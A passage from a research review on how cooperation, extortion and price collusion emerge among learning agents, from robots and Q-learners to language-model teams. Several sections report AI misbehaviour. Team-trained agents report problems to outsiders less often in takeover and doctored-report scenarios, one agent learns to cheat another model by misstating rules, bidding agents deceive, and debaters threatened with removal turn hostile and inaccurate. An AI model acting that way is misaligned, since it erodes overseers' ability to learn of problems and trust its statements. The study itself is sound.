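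*Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* describes robots that evolved to push tokens in an arena. When the arena held only large tokens, the robots evolved to work together to push them in all 20 repetitions. When it held both large and small tokens, groups of unrelated robots always came to specialise in the small ones, which were easier to move and worth just as much to the robot pushing them. Groups of related robots cooperated on the large tokens, even though this lowered their individual scores.

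In *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011) set the costs and benefits exactly. They simulated 200 groups of eight robots, each with 33 genes that determined the connections in a small neural network. A robot that brought a food item to the wall could keep a reward of c or give it up so that its seven companions would divide a reward of b. The researchers varied relatedness by changing the number of clones in each group. They combined five levels of relatedness with five ratios of cost to benefit, and ran 20 separate populations for 500 generations under each of the 25 combinations.

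Sharing evolved whenever r was greater than c/b. Where the two were equal, the level of sharing stayed near its starting value of one half and varied widely between populations, as expected when selection favours neither sharing nor keeping. Unrelated robots kept nearly everything, even when a shared item was worth a hundred times as much as a kept one. The robots could neither recognise their kin nor remember past encounters, so the result did not require them to work out whom to help. However, it does depend on a simple pay-off, in which a shared item brought the same benefit whether or not the recipients also shared. The experiment therefore did not test acts that work only when both sides take part.

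These clones evolved to share, but according to the derivation, copies trained with individual rewards will not learn to. The outcomes differ because Waibel and colleagues selected among many genomes. A genome for sharing often filled most of a group, so its carriers received much of what they gave. Reinforcement learning on one model instead compares that model's own actions in the situations it meets, and a copy that withholds help still receives help from the others. The robot result would apply if a developer ran several different models, each in a team of its own copies, and kept the model whose agents scored best.

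Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, proved a related result for learning agents that have separate policies. When partners meet at random, learning on average takes the whole population to defection. The researchers then added a rule that a pair stays together only if both cooperate. Cooperating now has a second effect, since it can preserve a good partnership. For encounters of two rounds, cooperation increases if

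b × (variance of p across the population) > 2c

Keeping a good partner is worthwhile only if a new one would probably be worse. In a population of identical agents, the probability of cooperating has zero variance, so under the rule they have no reason to cooperate. Because the variance of a probability cannot exceed one quarter, the benefit of cooperating in a two-round encounter must be more than eight times the cost, although the required ratio is lower in longer encounters. In simulations, a population that started out identical still developed a cluster of cooperators when the learning rate was high, because random differences between updates made the agents diverge. Agents that share weights cannot diverge in this way, but different instructions or experiences may still make them act differently.

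### Motives selected by group results

Group results can shape agents even if the developer doesn't directly give them a team reward. *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes et al., 2019) combined individual learning with selection on groups. Five agents at a time played one of two games about collecting apples. In Cleanup, apples grow only if an agent leaves the orchard to clean a river, which brings no reward. In Harvest, apples grow back only near other apples, so picking too fast ruins the field for everyone.

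Each agent learned from its own apples plus an internal bonus. A small network calculated the bonus from how well all five players were doing, so it could make an agent value the others' success. Reinforcement learning changed the agents' behaviour quickly, while selection changed the bonus networks slowly. Without the bonus, groups ended with a total of about 0 in Cleanup and 400 in Harvest. When each agent had its own bonus network, selected for that agent's returns, randomly formed groups did no better in Cleanup and only moderately better in Harvest.

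Two changes solved the problem. One was to sort agents so that cooperators played with cooperators, which worked only if the agents also had bonus networks. The other was to give all five players the same bonus network and select it by the group's total return. This worked even when the players met at random, and in Cleanup the network that evolved rewarded agents when other agents were rewarded. Wang and colleagues gave every agent perfect knowledge of the others' rewards, which real agents seldom have. Even so, the experiment shows that agents can learn from their own rewards while group performance determines what counts as rewarding. A developer who adjusts a scoring formula until teams perform well is doing much the same by hand.

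Making a team larger does not always help. In *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning*, Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022) gave each of six agents in Cleanup the average reward of its team. Agents working alone earned little, because most of them left the cleaning to others. Two teams of three and three teams of two both earned more than a single team of six, even though the single team had no conflict of interest. Its members most often settled on two pickers and four cleaners, while the smaller teams tended towards four pickers and two cleaners, which was more productive.

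A likely reason is that a large team's score is weak evidence of what any one member contributed. If N agents act independently and contribute equally, the correlation between one agent's act and the team's total is 1 ÷ √N, which is 0.5 in a team of four and 0.1 in a team of a hundred. On average, training still reinforces useful acts, but it takes more runs to distinguish them from acts that happened to accompany success.

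### Team rewards for language-model agents

All these experiments used small networks in simple worlds. Two studies from November 2026 instead trained teams of language-model agents with shared weights and a shared reward. One of them also compared individual and team rewards, almost exactly as the derivation describes.

In *s³*, Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) trained four copies of a small language model that could send one another messages whenever they chose. In one task, each agent received a private number and the team had to produce all four in ascending order. The team succeeded if any member submitted the full list. A successful team earned a reward of up to 1, minus at most a quarter for the text it had generated. The researchers ran eight teams on each problem, graded each team relative to the others, and gave all its members that same grade.

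Agents trained this way solved 93 per cent of new problems. When each agent instead earned a reward only for submitting a correct list itself, the agents solved 13 per cent. Those agents had the same weights and the same means of communication, and all of them would have done better if all had shared. But sending a number helped only the teammates who received it. During training, more and more agents read their messages before sending anything, and many eventually stopped sending. Sending a short message takes very little effort, so this suggests that even a small effort can be enough to stop agents from helping when they get nothing in return.

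The team-reward runs also show how a behaviour becomes more common when it covaries with reward. Early in training, few teams had every agent announce its number once to everybody. Teams that did so succeeded about 30 percentage points more often than teams that conversed in direct messages on the same problem. Training updates reinforced the announcements, and by the end about 80 per cent of teams used one announcement per agent. Jha and colleagues point out that behaviour common to successful and failed teams cancels out of the comparison between them, so once every team shares its numbers, training stops reinforcing sharing.

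In their other task, agents searched a branching set of rooms for an exit, and individual reward worked about as well as team reward. The researchers explain that sharing did not conflict with succeeding, because any agent could find the exit alone and reports from teammates helped it do so. The starting point may also have mattered, since the search agents began with demonstrations that already included messages, whereas the agents with private numbers had to learn to share from scratch. Training on individual reward may therefore have preserved a habit of sharing that it would not have created.

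The study used small models on two tasks, with one training run per condition, so the exact percentages could change. But the gap between 93 and 13 per cent is large, and it is in the direction expected from the algebra.

In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) applied a team reward on a much larger scale. They trained a model with 120 billion parameters to run small organisations, in which a chief executive agent hires up to eight specialists and all of them work through a message board. The agents shared one set of weights, and every word they generated received the same grade, with no attempt to estimate each agent's contribution. Training covered 147 kinds of task, including software projects and financial research.

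Over 200 training steps, the average score on 16 held-out benchmarks rose from 46.3 to 51.8 per cent. The way the organisations worked also changed. In software-building tasks, lead roles grew from about 1 to 11 per cent of hires, and the share of runs in which agents reviewed one another's work rose from 40 to 67 per cent. Neither change was rewarded separately. Training did penalise organisations that hired fewer specialists than their budget allowed, so working as a group was partly a direct requirement, but how the group divided its work was closer to a by-product of rewarding its results.

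Other researchers have had less success with a single undivided reward. In *LangMARL* (2026), performance fell clearly in two cooperative games when the system stopped assigning credit to individual agents and gave them all the same global reward. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) addresses free-riding, in which an agent contributes little and still collects the team's reward. Its method estimates how the team would have done without that agent's contribution and rewards the agent for the difference. A straightforward estimate requires many extra runs, which takes a lot of compute when each run is a long piece of text. Large batches may explain why Zarov and colleagues did not need such estimates, since averaging over many runs reduces the noise. Whatever the explanation, a developer can produce elaborate teamwork without identifying which acts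 of help improved the team's results.

### Cooperation outside the setting that rewarded it

So far, each act has had its own θ. Real models use many of the same weights in different situations, so an update made in one situation changes behaviour in others. Developers depend on this generalisation because they want a model to handle problems that were not in its training. It can also cause cooperation learned in one setting to appear in another where nobody rewarded it.

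Suppose we extend the model to an agent that meets two situations, A and B, and helps in 20 per cent of its runs in each. In each situation, θ is the sum of a part shared by both situations and a part specific to that one, and training changes the two parts equally. A team reward in A raises helping there to 90 per cent. Half of the change in θ is in the shared part, which raises helping in B from 20 to 60 per cent, although the agent has had no training there. If the developer later trains the agent in B on individual reward, helping will fall again, but slowly if helping reduces that reward only slightly.

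Radke and colleagues observed something that looks like this in a second experiment. Thirty agents played the prisoner's dilemma, again with each receiving its team's average reward. Suppose an agent has probability v of meeting a teammate but cannot tell in advance whether it has met one. The researchers calculated that cooperating pays if

v ≥ 2c ÷ (b + c)

With five teams of six, v was 0.2. This is below the threshold of one third for a cost of 1 and a benefit of 5, so an agent should defect. In the actual experiment, agents could see their partner's team, which made defecting against outsiders even more attractive. They learned almost immediately to cooperate with teammates. When the benefit was 2, they defected against everyone else, but when it was 5, they came to cooperate with outsiders too.

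The agents could have generalised from teammates to outsiders, since the same network chose their actions towards both. Reciprocity between teams may also explain the result, because agents could tell teams apart and a team that exploited others might have met more defection later. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations, but it shows that an agent's immediate incentive in a single encounter can poorly predict what it will learn to do there.

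The evidence from language models is less direct but closer to the systems that matter for oversight. Zarov and colleagues tested their trained organisations in scenarios involving a takeover from humans, a cyberattack and a doctored safety report. The agents continued to refuse harmful acts almost without exception, and at every stage of training at least 99 per cent of those asked to sign the doctored report refused. Their willingness to report problems to people outside the organisation changed more. It fell persistently in the takeover and cyberattack scenarios, but dipped and then recovered in the doctored report scenario.

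Training had rewarded the organisation's results but never reporting to outsiders. The researchers suspect that this missing reward caused the decline, but they did not isolate the cause. The agents could also have learned to prefer dealing with colleagues, or generally lost habits that training no longer exercised. The results do not suggest that team reward makes agents broadly more cooperative, because cooperation in the researchers' other tests varied with the incentives and did not improve uniformly.

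Generalisation is still a plausible source of unintended coordination, because it can explain why agents help others to their own disadvantage when the current reward does not favour it. Some of the OpenAI agents of July 2026 risked their own results to gather information for others, so what OpenAI has disclosed about their earlier training matters as well as how it scored their tasks at the time. A direct test would be to train two copies of one model on the same tasks, one with team rewards and the other with individual rewards, and then place each among copies of itself in a setting that rewards only individual success. If the team-trained copies helped one another more at first, the difference would have come from their earlier training, and further training on individual rewards would show how long it lasts.

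## How rivals learn to cooperate through repeated encounters and group rivalry

Even without a team reward, rivals can learn to cooperate if they meet more than once. A player that defects in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma faces no later consequences, but in a repeated game, its partner may be less cooperative in the next round.

### How much future cooperation needs

The payoffs are the same as before: both players get 3 if they both cooperate and 1 if they both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. After every round, the game continues with probability δ. Both players follow grim trigger, a strategy of cooperating until the other player defects and then defecting forever.

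Against grim trigger, a player that always cooperates expects to earn 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, or 3 ÷ (1 − δ). A player that defects from the start gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, so it expects 5 + δ ÷ (1 − δ). Multiplying both totals by 1 − δ turns the comparison into 3 against 5 − 4δ. Cooperating is therefore at least as good when

δ ≥ (5 − 3) ÷ (5 − 1) = 0.5

A game with a δ of 0.5 lasts two rounds on average, so the players can cooperate without expecting a long future, as long as they don't know which round will be the last. If both knew, neither would have a reason to cooperate in that round, which would remove the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start.

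Milder punishment sustains cooperation only when future rounds matter more. A player using tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies its partner's previous move. Its partner could alternate between defecting and cooperating, earning 5 and then 0, which earns more than steady cooperation unless δ is at least 2/3. Grim trigger has a lower threshold, but it cannot recover from a mistake. If two grim-trigger players each defect by accident in 1 per cent of rounds, their cooperation will last about 50 rounds on average. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which GPT-4, a model now long out of date, behaved much like a grim-trigger player. It switched permanently to defection after a single defection by its partner, even if the partner went back to cooperating.

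### Why learners may not get there

When δ is above the threshold, two grim trigger players are in equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by changing its strategy alone. But two players that always defect are also in equilibrium, however long the game lasts, because a player that cooperates with a permanent defector only lowers its own score. So cooperation can survive above the threshold, but players that start out defecting may never begin to cooperate.

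A rough calculation shows how much the starting point matters. Suppose a share x of a population plays grim trigger and the rest always defect. When it meets a grim trigger player, another grim trigger player earns (4δ − 2) ÷ (1 − δ) more than a permanent defector would. When it meets a defector, it earns 1 less, because it cooperates in the first round for nothing. Grim trigger is therefore the better strategy overall only if

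x > (1 − δ) ÷ (3δ − 1)

With a δ of 0.6, cooperation is worthwhile only if more than half the population already plays grim trigger. The required share falls to a fifth with a δ of 0.75 and to about 6 per cent with a δ of 0.9. Just above the threshold of 0.5, cooperation is possible in principle but worthwhile only if almost the whole population already cooperates.

Experiments with people fit this pattern. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pools data on 2,415 participants from 15 papers to predict how often people would cooperate in the opening round of a game with one particular set of payoffs. When the chance of another round was about 0.9, the predicted rate rose from 62 per cent in a person's first game to 81 per cent in the fifteenth. When the chance was about 0.1, it fell from 49 to 20 per cent. The paper concludes that most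 people will not cooperate merely because a cooperative equilibrium exists, and that cooperation rates are high only when cooperating is still a good choice for someone unsure what the other player will do.

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran similar tests on six language models, telling each to maximise its own points in four kinds of social dilemma. They scored payoffs on a scale from 0 per cent, when everyone defects, to 100 per cent, when everyone cooperates. The models averaged 7 per cent in one-shot games and 59 per cent when they had a fixed partner and a 0.8 chance of another round. When partners changed every round but the models could see each new partner's recent record, the average was only 32 per cent. It fell to 23 per cent when they could also see the records of their partners' past partners.

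The researchers then simulated a population of users who gradually switched to the models that scored best. The average fell to 2 per cent in the one-shot games and rose to 99 per cent in the repeated games. The simulation changed only how common each existing model was and did not retrain any of them, but it still shows that selection for individual payoff can favour cooperators in one setting and eliminate them in another.

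Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, found that ordinary reinforcement learning reduced cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They trained models from several families, each playing against itself, and called the two actions A and B so that the models could not simply recognise the game. Every model started out earning more than the payoff for mutual defection, but its earnings fell towards that payoff during training.

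Repeated encounters alone were not enough to produce cooperation here, probably because an agent can learn from retaliation only if its partner already retaliates. While the partner keeps cooperating after a defection, defecting earns more and training strengthens it. Once both agents defect, neither gains by being the first to cooperate. The training update also does not account for how an agent's current move will change what its partner learns. Adding earlier versions of the same agent as opponents did not help by itself.

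Adding an extra term to the update did help. When the agent has recently done well, the term strengthens actions that benefit its partner, and when the agent has done badly, it strengthens actions that harm the partner. In the repeated dilemma, agents trained with the term earned 2.96 points per round, compared with 1.0 for agents trained without it. Two of eight training runs still ended in greedy play. The method also needs access to the partner's rewards during training, so the designer intends the cooperation it produces.

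### How mutual extortion can lead to cooperation

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, obtained cooperation by changing the mix of opponents that agents faced in training. The agents learned only from their own rewards, and nothing in the training favoured a partner's success.

The agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma of 100 rounds with payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −1, which also give a threshold of 0.5. Each agent played half of its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy made up of five random probabilities of cooperating: one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The agent was not told which kind of opponent it had and could find out only by watching how the opponent played. The researchers repeated the experiment with ten random seeds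 and two learning methods, and with both methods the learning agents came to cooperate with one another.

Weis and colleagues explain the result in three steps, each of which they tested separately. First, they trained an agent against the random fixed strategies alone. No single way of playing does well against all of these, because it is better to cooperate with an opponent that returns cooperation and to exploit one that ignores how the agent plays. The agent learned to work out its opponent's strategy during the game and adjust to it. Researchers call this in-context learning because the agent's behaviour changes with what it has seen so far while its weights stay the same.

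In the second step, they froze that agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion, which here means making cooperation worthwhile for the other player while keeping most of the gain. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* credits the discovery of extortion to Press and Dyson, who proved that a player who remembers only the previous round can force a fixed relationship between the two players' long-run payoffs.

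With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, for example, an extorter can cooperate with probability 11/13 after both players cooperated, 1/2 after it alone cooperated, 7/26 after it alone defected, and never after both defected. A partner that always defects against it ends up with 1 point per round. If the partner always cooperates, the extorter cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11, so the partner averages 1.91 points and the extorter 3.73. The partner does better by cooperating, but for every point it gains over mutual defection, the extorter gains three.

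An adaptable player is vulnerable to extortion because it looks for the best reply. The frozen agent cooperated more because doing so raised its reward, which let its opponent take advantage of it. Extortion sometimes works on people too. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* describes experiments in which extortionate programs did better than generous ones when the game was long and the human players knew they faced a computer.

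Two fixed extorters of the kind just described would both gain nothing, because each insists on three times the other's gain and only zero satisfies both. In the third step, Weis and colleagues started two agents from the extortionate behaviour they had learned and trained them against each other. Unlike fixed extorters, these agents could still adapt during a game. As each tried to push the other into cooperating, both cooperated more, and the weight updates then strengthened the change. With the simpler of the two learning methods, some of these pairs later went back to defecting, so this step is less dependable than the first two.

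Two further experiments support the explanation. In one, the researchers told each agent at the start of a game whether it faced another learner or a fixed strategy, and which fixed strategy it was. In the other, they removed the fixed strategies so that learning agents met only each other. Both changes led to mutual defection. An agent that knows its opponent has no need to adapt during the game, and one that always meets the same kind of opponent never learns to adapt. Without adaptability, neither agent can gain by extortion, and the pressure towards cooperation disappears.

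These networks were small, with an internal memory of 128 numbers, and played a single two-player game. The mechanism might fail in larger groups, because a player that defects to punish one partner also harms the others. *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game* similarly notes that an individual has very little control over its co-players in a large group. Weis and colleagues expect the mechanism to extend to large models, which already train on varied material and adapt to what they read. This is plausible, but their experiment does not test it. The language models that Piche and colleagues trained could also adapt during a game, and they learned to defect. However, those models played only against themselves or earlier versions of themselves, which is closer to the experiment without fixed strategies than to the one that produced cooperation.

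Extortion can also remain profitable if the scoring gives a bonus for beating the other player. People often resist an extorter by refusing to cooperate, but *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* reports that extorters keep extorting when they stand to earn such a bonus. In the extreme case, each agent's reward is its own points minus its opponent's, which makes the game zero-sum. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are then both worth 0, so repeating the game gives two players no reason to cooperate.

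### Letting agents choose their partners

Selfish learners have also learned to cooperate when they could choose whom to play. Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019), in *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, trained agents with separate networks to maximise their own payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma. When paired at random, the agents all learned to defect. They learned to cooperate in another version, where each agent could see what every other agent had done in its last round and pick one to play with, and the chosen agent could not refuse.

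The population then went through four phases. At first, almost all the agents defected. Next, they learned to pick partners that had just cooperated, and exploited them. As a side effect, cooperators were chosen more often and so had more chances to earn. Some agents then learned to retaliate against exploiters and cooperate with cooperators. After about 15,000 episodes, most of the population was playing something like tit-for-tat.

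These agents needed to see only one past action. Tewolde and colleagues gave their language models a longer record but assigned partners at random, and got rather little cooperation. The two experiments differ in many other ways, but the contrast suggests that a reputation matters more when an agent with a bad one loses future partners.

### Teams with a common opponent

Competition between groups can add another reason to cooperate. Efferson and colleagues proposed in 2024 that neither repeated encounters nor group rivalry reliably produces human cooperation alone, but that the two together produce a lot of it, even between people who have never met. They called this super-additive cooperation because the combination has a larger effect than either part. Their evidence included an experiment in Papua New Guinea.

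*Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (Tonini and Galke, 2025) tested three small open models for the same effect. In each tournament, six copies of one model played prisoner's dilemma matches that could run for many rounds. Players could leave a match early, and each could play only a limited number of rounds across the whole tournament. The researchers labelled the choices "action_a" and "action_b", and hid a new opponent's identity in the first round of the match.

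Each model played five tournaments in each of three conditions. In the repeated-interaction condition, all six agents played one another, and each was prompted to get the highest personal score. In the group-competition condition, agents in two teams of three played only against the opposing team, and the stated goal was the highest group score. In the combined condition, agents played both teammates and opponents, and the goal was the highest group and personal score. The table shows how often the agents cooperated over all rounds and in first rounds only.

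| Model | Rounds counted | Repeated interaction | Group competition | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3** | All | 22% | 23% | 32% |
| | First only | 27% | 26% | 39% |
| **Phi4** | All | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| | First only | 29% | 29% | 43% |
| **Cogito** | All | 50% | 59% | 55% |
| | First only | 61% | 71% | 65% |

Qwen3 and Phi4 cooperated most when repeated encounters were combined with group rivalry, as the theory predicts. Cogito instead cooperated most when it played only against the other team. It also did worst on questions about the rules and state of the game, which led Tonini and Galke to suspect that it had not understood the game. They may be right, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the result.

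The bigger problem is that the conditions differed in more than rivalry. Each condition's prompt stated a different goal, and no model was learning, since the weights stayed fixed. Two teammates who both cooperate earn their team 6 points, compared with 5 if one defects and 2 if both do. An agent that wants a high group score should therefore cooperate with a teammate whatever the teammate does. In the combined condition, 6 of the 15 pairings were between teammates, while the group competition condition had none. Tonini and Galke found that the extra cooperation came mainly from matches between teammates.

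So the agents may just have been following an instruction to help their team, much as they would under a team reward. We can't tell how much the rivalry contributed, because the experiment had no condition in which teams shared a goal but faced no opponents. Matches could also last many rounds in all three conditions, so the "group competition" condition did not separate the effect of rivalry from that of repeated play.

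The first-round results are more interesting because the agents did not yet know whether they faced a teammate. But two of every five opponents in the combined condition were teammates, so cooperating at the start could still help the team. The first-round uncertainty ranges for the combined condition and repeated interaction also overlap.

A smaller discrepancy is that the paper's table gives payoffs of 0 each for mutual defection and −1 to a lone cooperator, while the prompt it prints gives 1 and 0. The agents would have acted on the prompt's payoffs, for which the grim trigger threshold is 0.5 rather than the 0.4 implied by the table.

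### When agents compete to survive

*The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli, 2026) shows how much the stated goal can matter. In its simulation, five agents running on small models of 4 to 9 billion parameters had a supply of energy that they used up by generating text. Larger models used more energy. Agents regained energy by answering exam questions, and an agent that ran out stopped until another agent donated some. The simulation lasted up to 30 rounds. The researchers ran it five times with agents told to maximise their own energy and five times with agents told to maximise the total energy of all agents.

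With the individual goal, no agent in the main experiment donated energy. With the shared goal, one small model donated on 29 per cent of its turns, and three others donated less often. Nearly all the donations went to the two larger models, which used energy fastest. The donations kept those models active for longer, but the model that donated most ran out of energy in two of five runs, which had never happened to it under the individual goal. Every agent also used more energy than it gained. The donations had sustained the agents least able to support themselves, so they probably did the group little good.

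Both versions of the simulation had repeated encounters, a record of past rounds and a discussion before each decision. Since donations depended on the stated goal, these features evidently did not produce donations by themselves. The individual goal did not lead to open hostility either. When the researchers added an option to sabotage a job, one agent used it four times and the others never did. Self-interest appeared more in the advice agents gave each other. Under the individual goal, they more often recommended the same job to several rivals, who would then have to split the reward, and some asked for donations.

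A stronger threat can do more damage. In *The Hunger Game Debate* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025), four leading models of the time debated questions together. In one version, the researchers told the models that only one could win and that the loser would be "removed from the platform". This raised a combined score for boasting, insults, flattery and alarmist language from 0.25 to 1.15 on open research questions, and from 0.27 to 1.18 on persuasive essays. Factual accuracy, scored from 0 to 1, fell from 0.28 to 0.10 on the research questions and from 0.50 to 0.26 on the essays.

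Adding a neutral judge that commented on the substance of each answer reduced the hostile behaviour and restored some of the lost accuracy on the open questions, but it lowered accuracy on a test with definite answers. Similarly, the bidding agents in *Evolving Deception* (2026) deceived by default, and when explicitly permitted to deceive, they did so more without winning more often.

These results are consistent with the experiments in which competition led to cooperation. Ma and colleagues told each agent that only one could win, so an agent had little to gain from making its rivals look good, whereas two rivals in the prisoner's dilemma can both do well.

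### Conditions that favour cooperation between rivals

Repetition is the best supported of these conditions. It has a clear theoretical basis, it raised cooperation among both people and language models, and without it, selection for individual payoff reduced cooperation. But repetition makes cooperation possible without making it likely, since the models that Piche and colleagues trained played a repeated game and still learned to defect.

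Agents also need some memory of what others have done, or they cannot treat a cooperator differently from a defector. The amount of memory seems to matter less. Remembering one past action was enough for the agents that chose their partners, and in the tests by Tewolde and colleagues, additional records slightly reduced cooperation.

The third condition is a partner whose behaviour responds to the agent's own. Piche and colleagues trained an agent against a fixed copy of a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, in a bargaining game, and it learned to cheat that model by misstating the rules. When they trained an agent against one of their own reciprocating agents, it learned to cooperate because cheating no longer benefited it. Agents that face many different opponents may become responsive in this way without anyone planning it. For instance, pricing programs in a busy market repeatedly meet the same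 competitors and can record and react to their prices.

A common rival is the least certain of the four factors. Weis and colleagues trained agents that cooperated without one, so it isn't necessary. Tonini and Galke's experiment combined a common rival with a team goal, and most of the additional cooperation went to teammates. A common rival may therefore affect whom agents help more than whether they learn to cooperate.

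## Price collusion between competing algorithms and language models

Cooperation between rivals requires repeated encounters and memory, and competing sellers often have both. When sellers cooperate, customers usually pay more. Economists have built simulated markets to test whether pricing programs will raise prices together without being told to.

### The standard pricing experiment

In the usual design, two simulated sellers each use a separate program to set prices. In each round, both programs choose a price at the same time, the simulation calculates each seller's sales, and each program receives only its own seller's profit as its reward. The programs cannot exchange messages, and all they can observe about each other is the prices they charged in earlier rounds.

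Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, ran the founding experiment with Q-learning, an older form of reinforcement learning that keeps a table of estimates. Each entry Q(s, a) estimates the total future profit from charging price a when the two sellers' last prices were s. With 15 possible prices for each seller, there are 225 possible values of s and 3,375 entries in the table. After each round, the program updates the entry it has just used:

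new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × (profit + δ × highest Q in the new situation)

As before, α is the learning rate. δ is the weight of the next round's profit relative to this round's, and it works like the chance of another round in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Calvano and colleagues set δ to 0.95. The program picks prices at random at first, then increasingly chooses the price with the highest estimate. Each seller has its own table, so the two programs share no values that training could change.

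Two reference prices make the outcome measurable. At the competitive price, neither seller could earn more in a single round by changing its own price. In this market, where the item costs 1, that price is about 1.47. The monopoly price of about 1.92 is what a single owner of both sellers would charge. The profit index places the actual outcome between them:

index = (profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

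With 100 potential customers, each seller would earn 22.29 per round at the competitive price and 33.75 at the monopoly price. A seller that earns 27.19 has captured 4.90 of the 11.46 that each could gain by not competing, so its index is about 0.43.

### High prices without an agreement

Calvano and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and speed of exploration. The average index was between 0.70 and 0.90 for all of them, and about 0.85 in the setting they examined most closely. The index fell to 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four. Learning was slow, and for combinations in the middle of the range, the programs needed about 850,000 rounds on average before their strategies settled.

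To see what kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues took pairs of programs that had finished learning and forced one seller to cut its price for a single round. If both had been charging 1.78, the other seller typically dropped its price to about 1.54 in the next round, and the two then returned to their old prices, in most cases within five to seven rounds. The forced cut lowered the first seller's long-run profit by 3 to 4 per cent on average and was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases. The researchers concluded that the programs had learned to punish undercutting temporarily.

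Two controls support that reading. Programs with no memory of past prices, which cannot punish rivals, ended up close to competitive pricing. Short-sighted programs did too. With δ at 0.35, just below the threshold of about 0.40 at which grim trigger could sustain monopoly prices in this market, the index was only 0.16, and the coarse list of permitted prices alone could account for 0.12 of that.

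### Punishment or failed learning?

High prices could also result from programs that learn badly. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) distinguishes genuine collusion, in which rewards and punishments sustain high prices, from spurious collusion, in which the programs have failed to discover that undercutting would be more profitable.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, Banchio and Mantegazza (2022) describe one way this failure can happen, which they call spontaneous coupling. Suppose two programs without memory play the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier. Each keeps one estimate for cooperating and one for defecting, and after every round it moves the estimate for the action it took a tenth of the way towards the payoff it got. While both cooperate, the estimate for cooperating stays near 3. Each program occasionally tries defecting, which yields 5, so the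 estimate for defecting climbs until both programs switch to it. Each then gets only 1 per round, and its estimate for defecting drops below 3 within seven rounds, even if it had reached 5. The estimate for cooperating is still near 3 because neither program has cooperated in the meantime, so both go back to cooperating. They tend to go back together because they have had the same run of poor payoffs.

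In this cycle, both programs hold estimates of what cooperating is worth that are out of date in the same way. Neither has punished the other. Banchio and Mantegazza proved that programs avoid this cycle if they update their estimates for all actions at the same speed, for example by working out after each round what the other actions would have earned.

Stale estimates cannot fully explain the 2020 results, since Calvano's programs priced almost competitively when they had no memory. But the forced price cut is weaker evidence of punishment than it seems. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the same market, switched off learning and ran a longer series of tests on them. Their collusion index had the same form but used prices instead of profits.

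| Test | Expected if punishment sustains the prices | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Force one seller to cut its price for a round** | Rival cuts too, and cheating does not pay | Rival cut in 99% of pairs; cheating did not pay in 92% |
| **Force one seller to raise its price** | Rival has no reason to retaliate | Rival cut its price in 94% of pairs |
| **Match sellers with partners from other pairs** | Some collusion survives | Index fell from 0.67 to 0.13 |
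| **Replace the rival with a grim-trigger program** | Seller keeps cooperating | 77% undercut it within four rounds |
| **Calculate the most profitable way to cheat** | No way of cheating pays | Cheating raised profit by 17.5% on average |

The forced price rise is less damaging to the case for collusion than it may appear, because a seller could follow a rule of punishing any departure from the usual price, including an increase. Such a rule could also explain why collusion is lost with a new partner, since two sellers that had settled on different prices would each punish the other's price as a departure. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested this explanation by matching sellers whose original pairs had settled on the same price, and the index fell just as far.

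Punishment sustains a price only if no seller can profit by deviating from it. The calculation of the best way to cheat shows that at least one seller could do so in all but one of the 1,024 pairs. The 2020 test missed this because a one-round price cut followed by a return to normal is seldom profitable. In the profitable plans, the seller keeps deviating and takes the rival's reaction into account. To find such a plan, a seller would need to know the rival's entire table or experiment at length, and programs that have stopped exploring do neither.

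Calvano and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. After a small forced cut, both sellers in their experiment cut prices further before recovering, which would be odd if prices were drifting back to a resting point. They also found that about half of their pairs ended in equilibrium, and that imperfect play caused an average loss of only 0.2 per cent. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think this figure reflects single-step changes, not longer plans. When they retrained five pairs using Calvano's stopping rule, a seller could still gain 10.4 per cent on average by following the best plan. A return to the old price is also poor evidence of a strategy, because when they ran the forced cut on tables filled with random numbers, prices returned exactly to their starting point in 70 per cent of trials, compared with 99 per cent for trained pairs.

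Another reply is that better algorithms might genuinely collude. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that more advanced programs learned collusive strategies that are best responses to each other, and did so much faster than Q-learning, though only in some runs. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) points to work in which more advanced programs earned more than Q-learning without colluding, so greater sophistication does not always lead to collusion.

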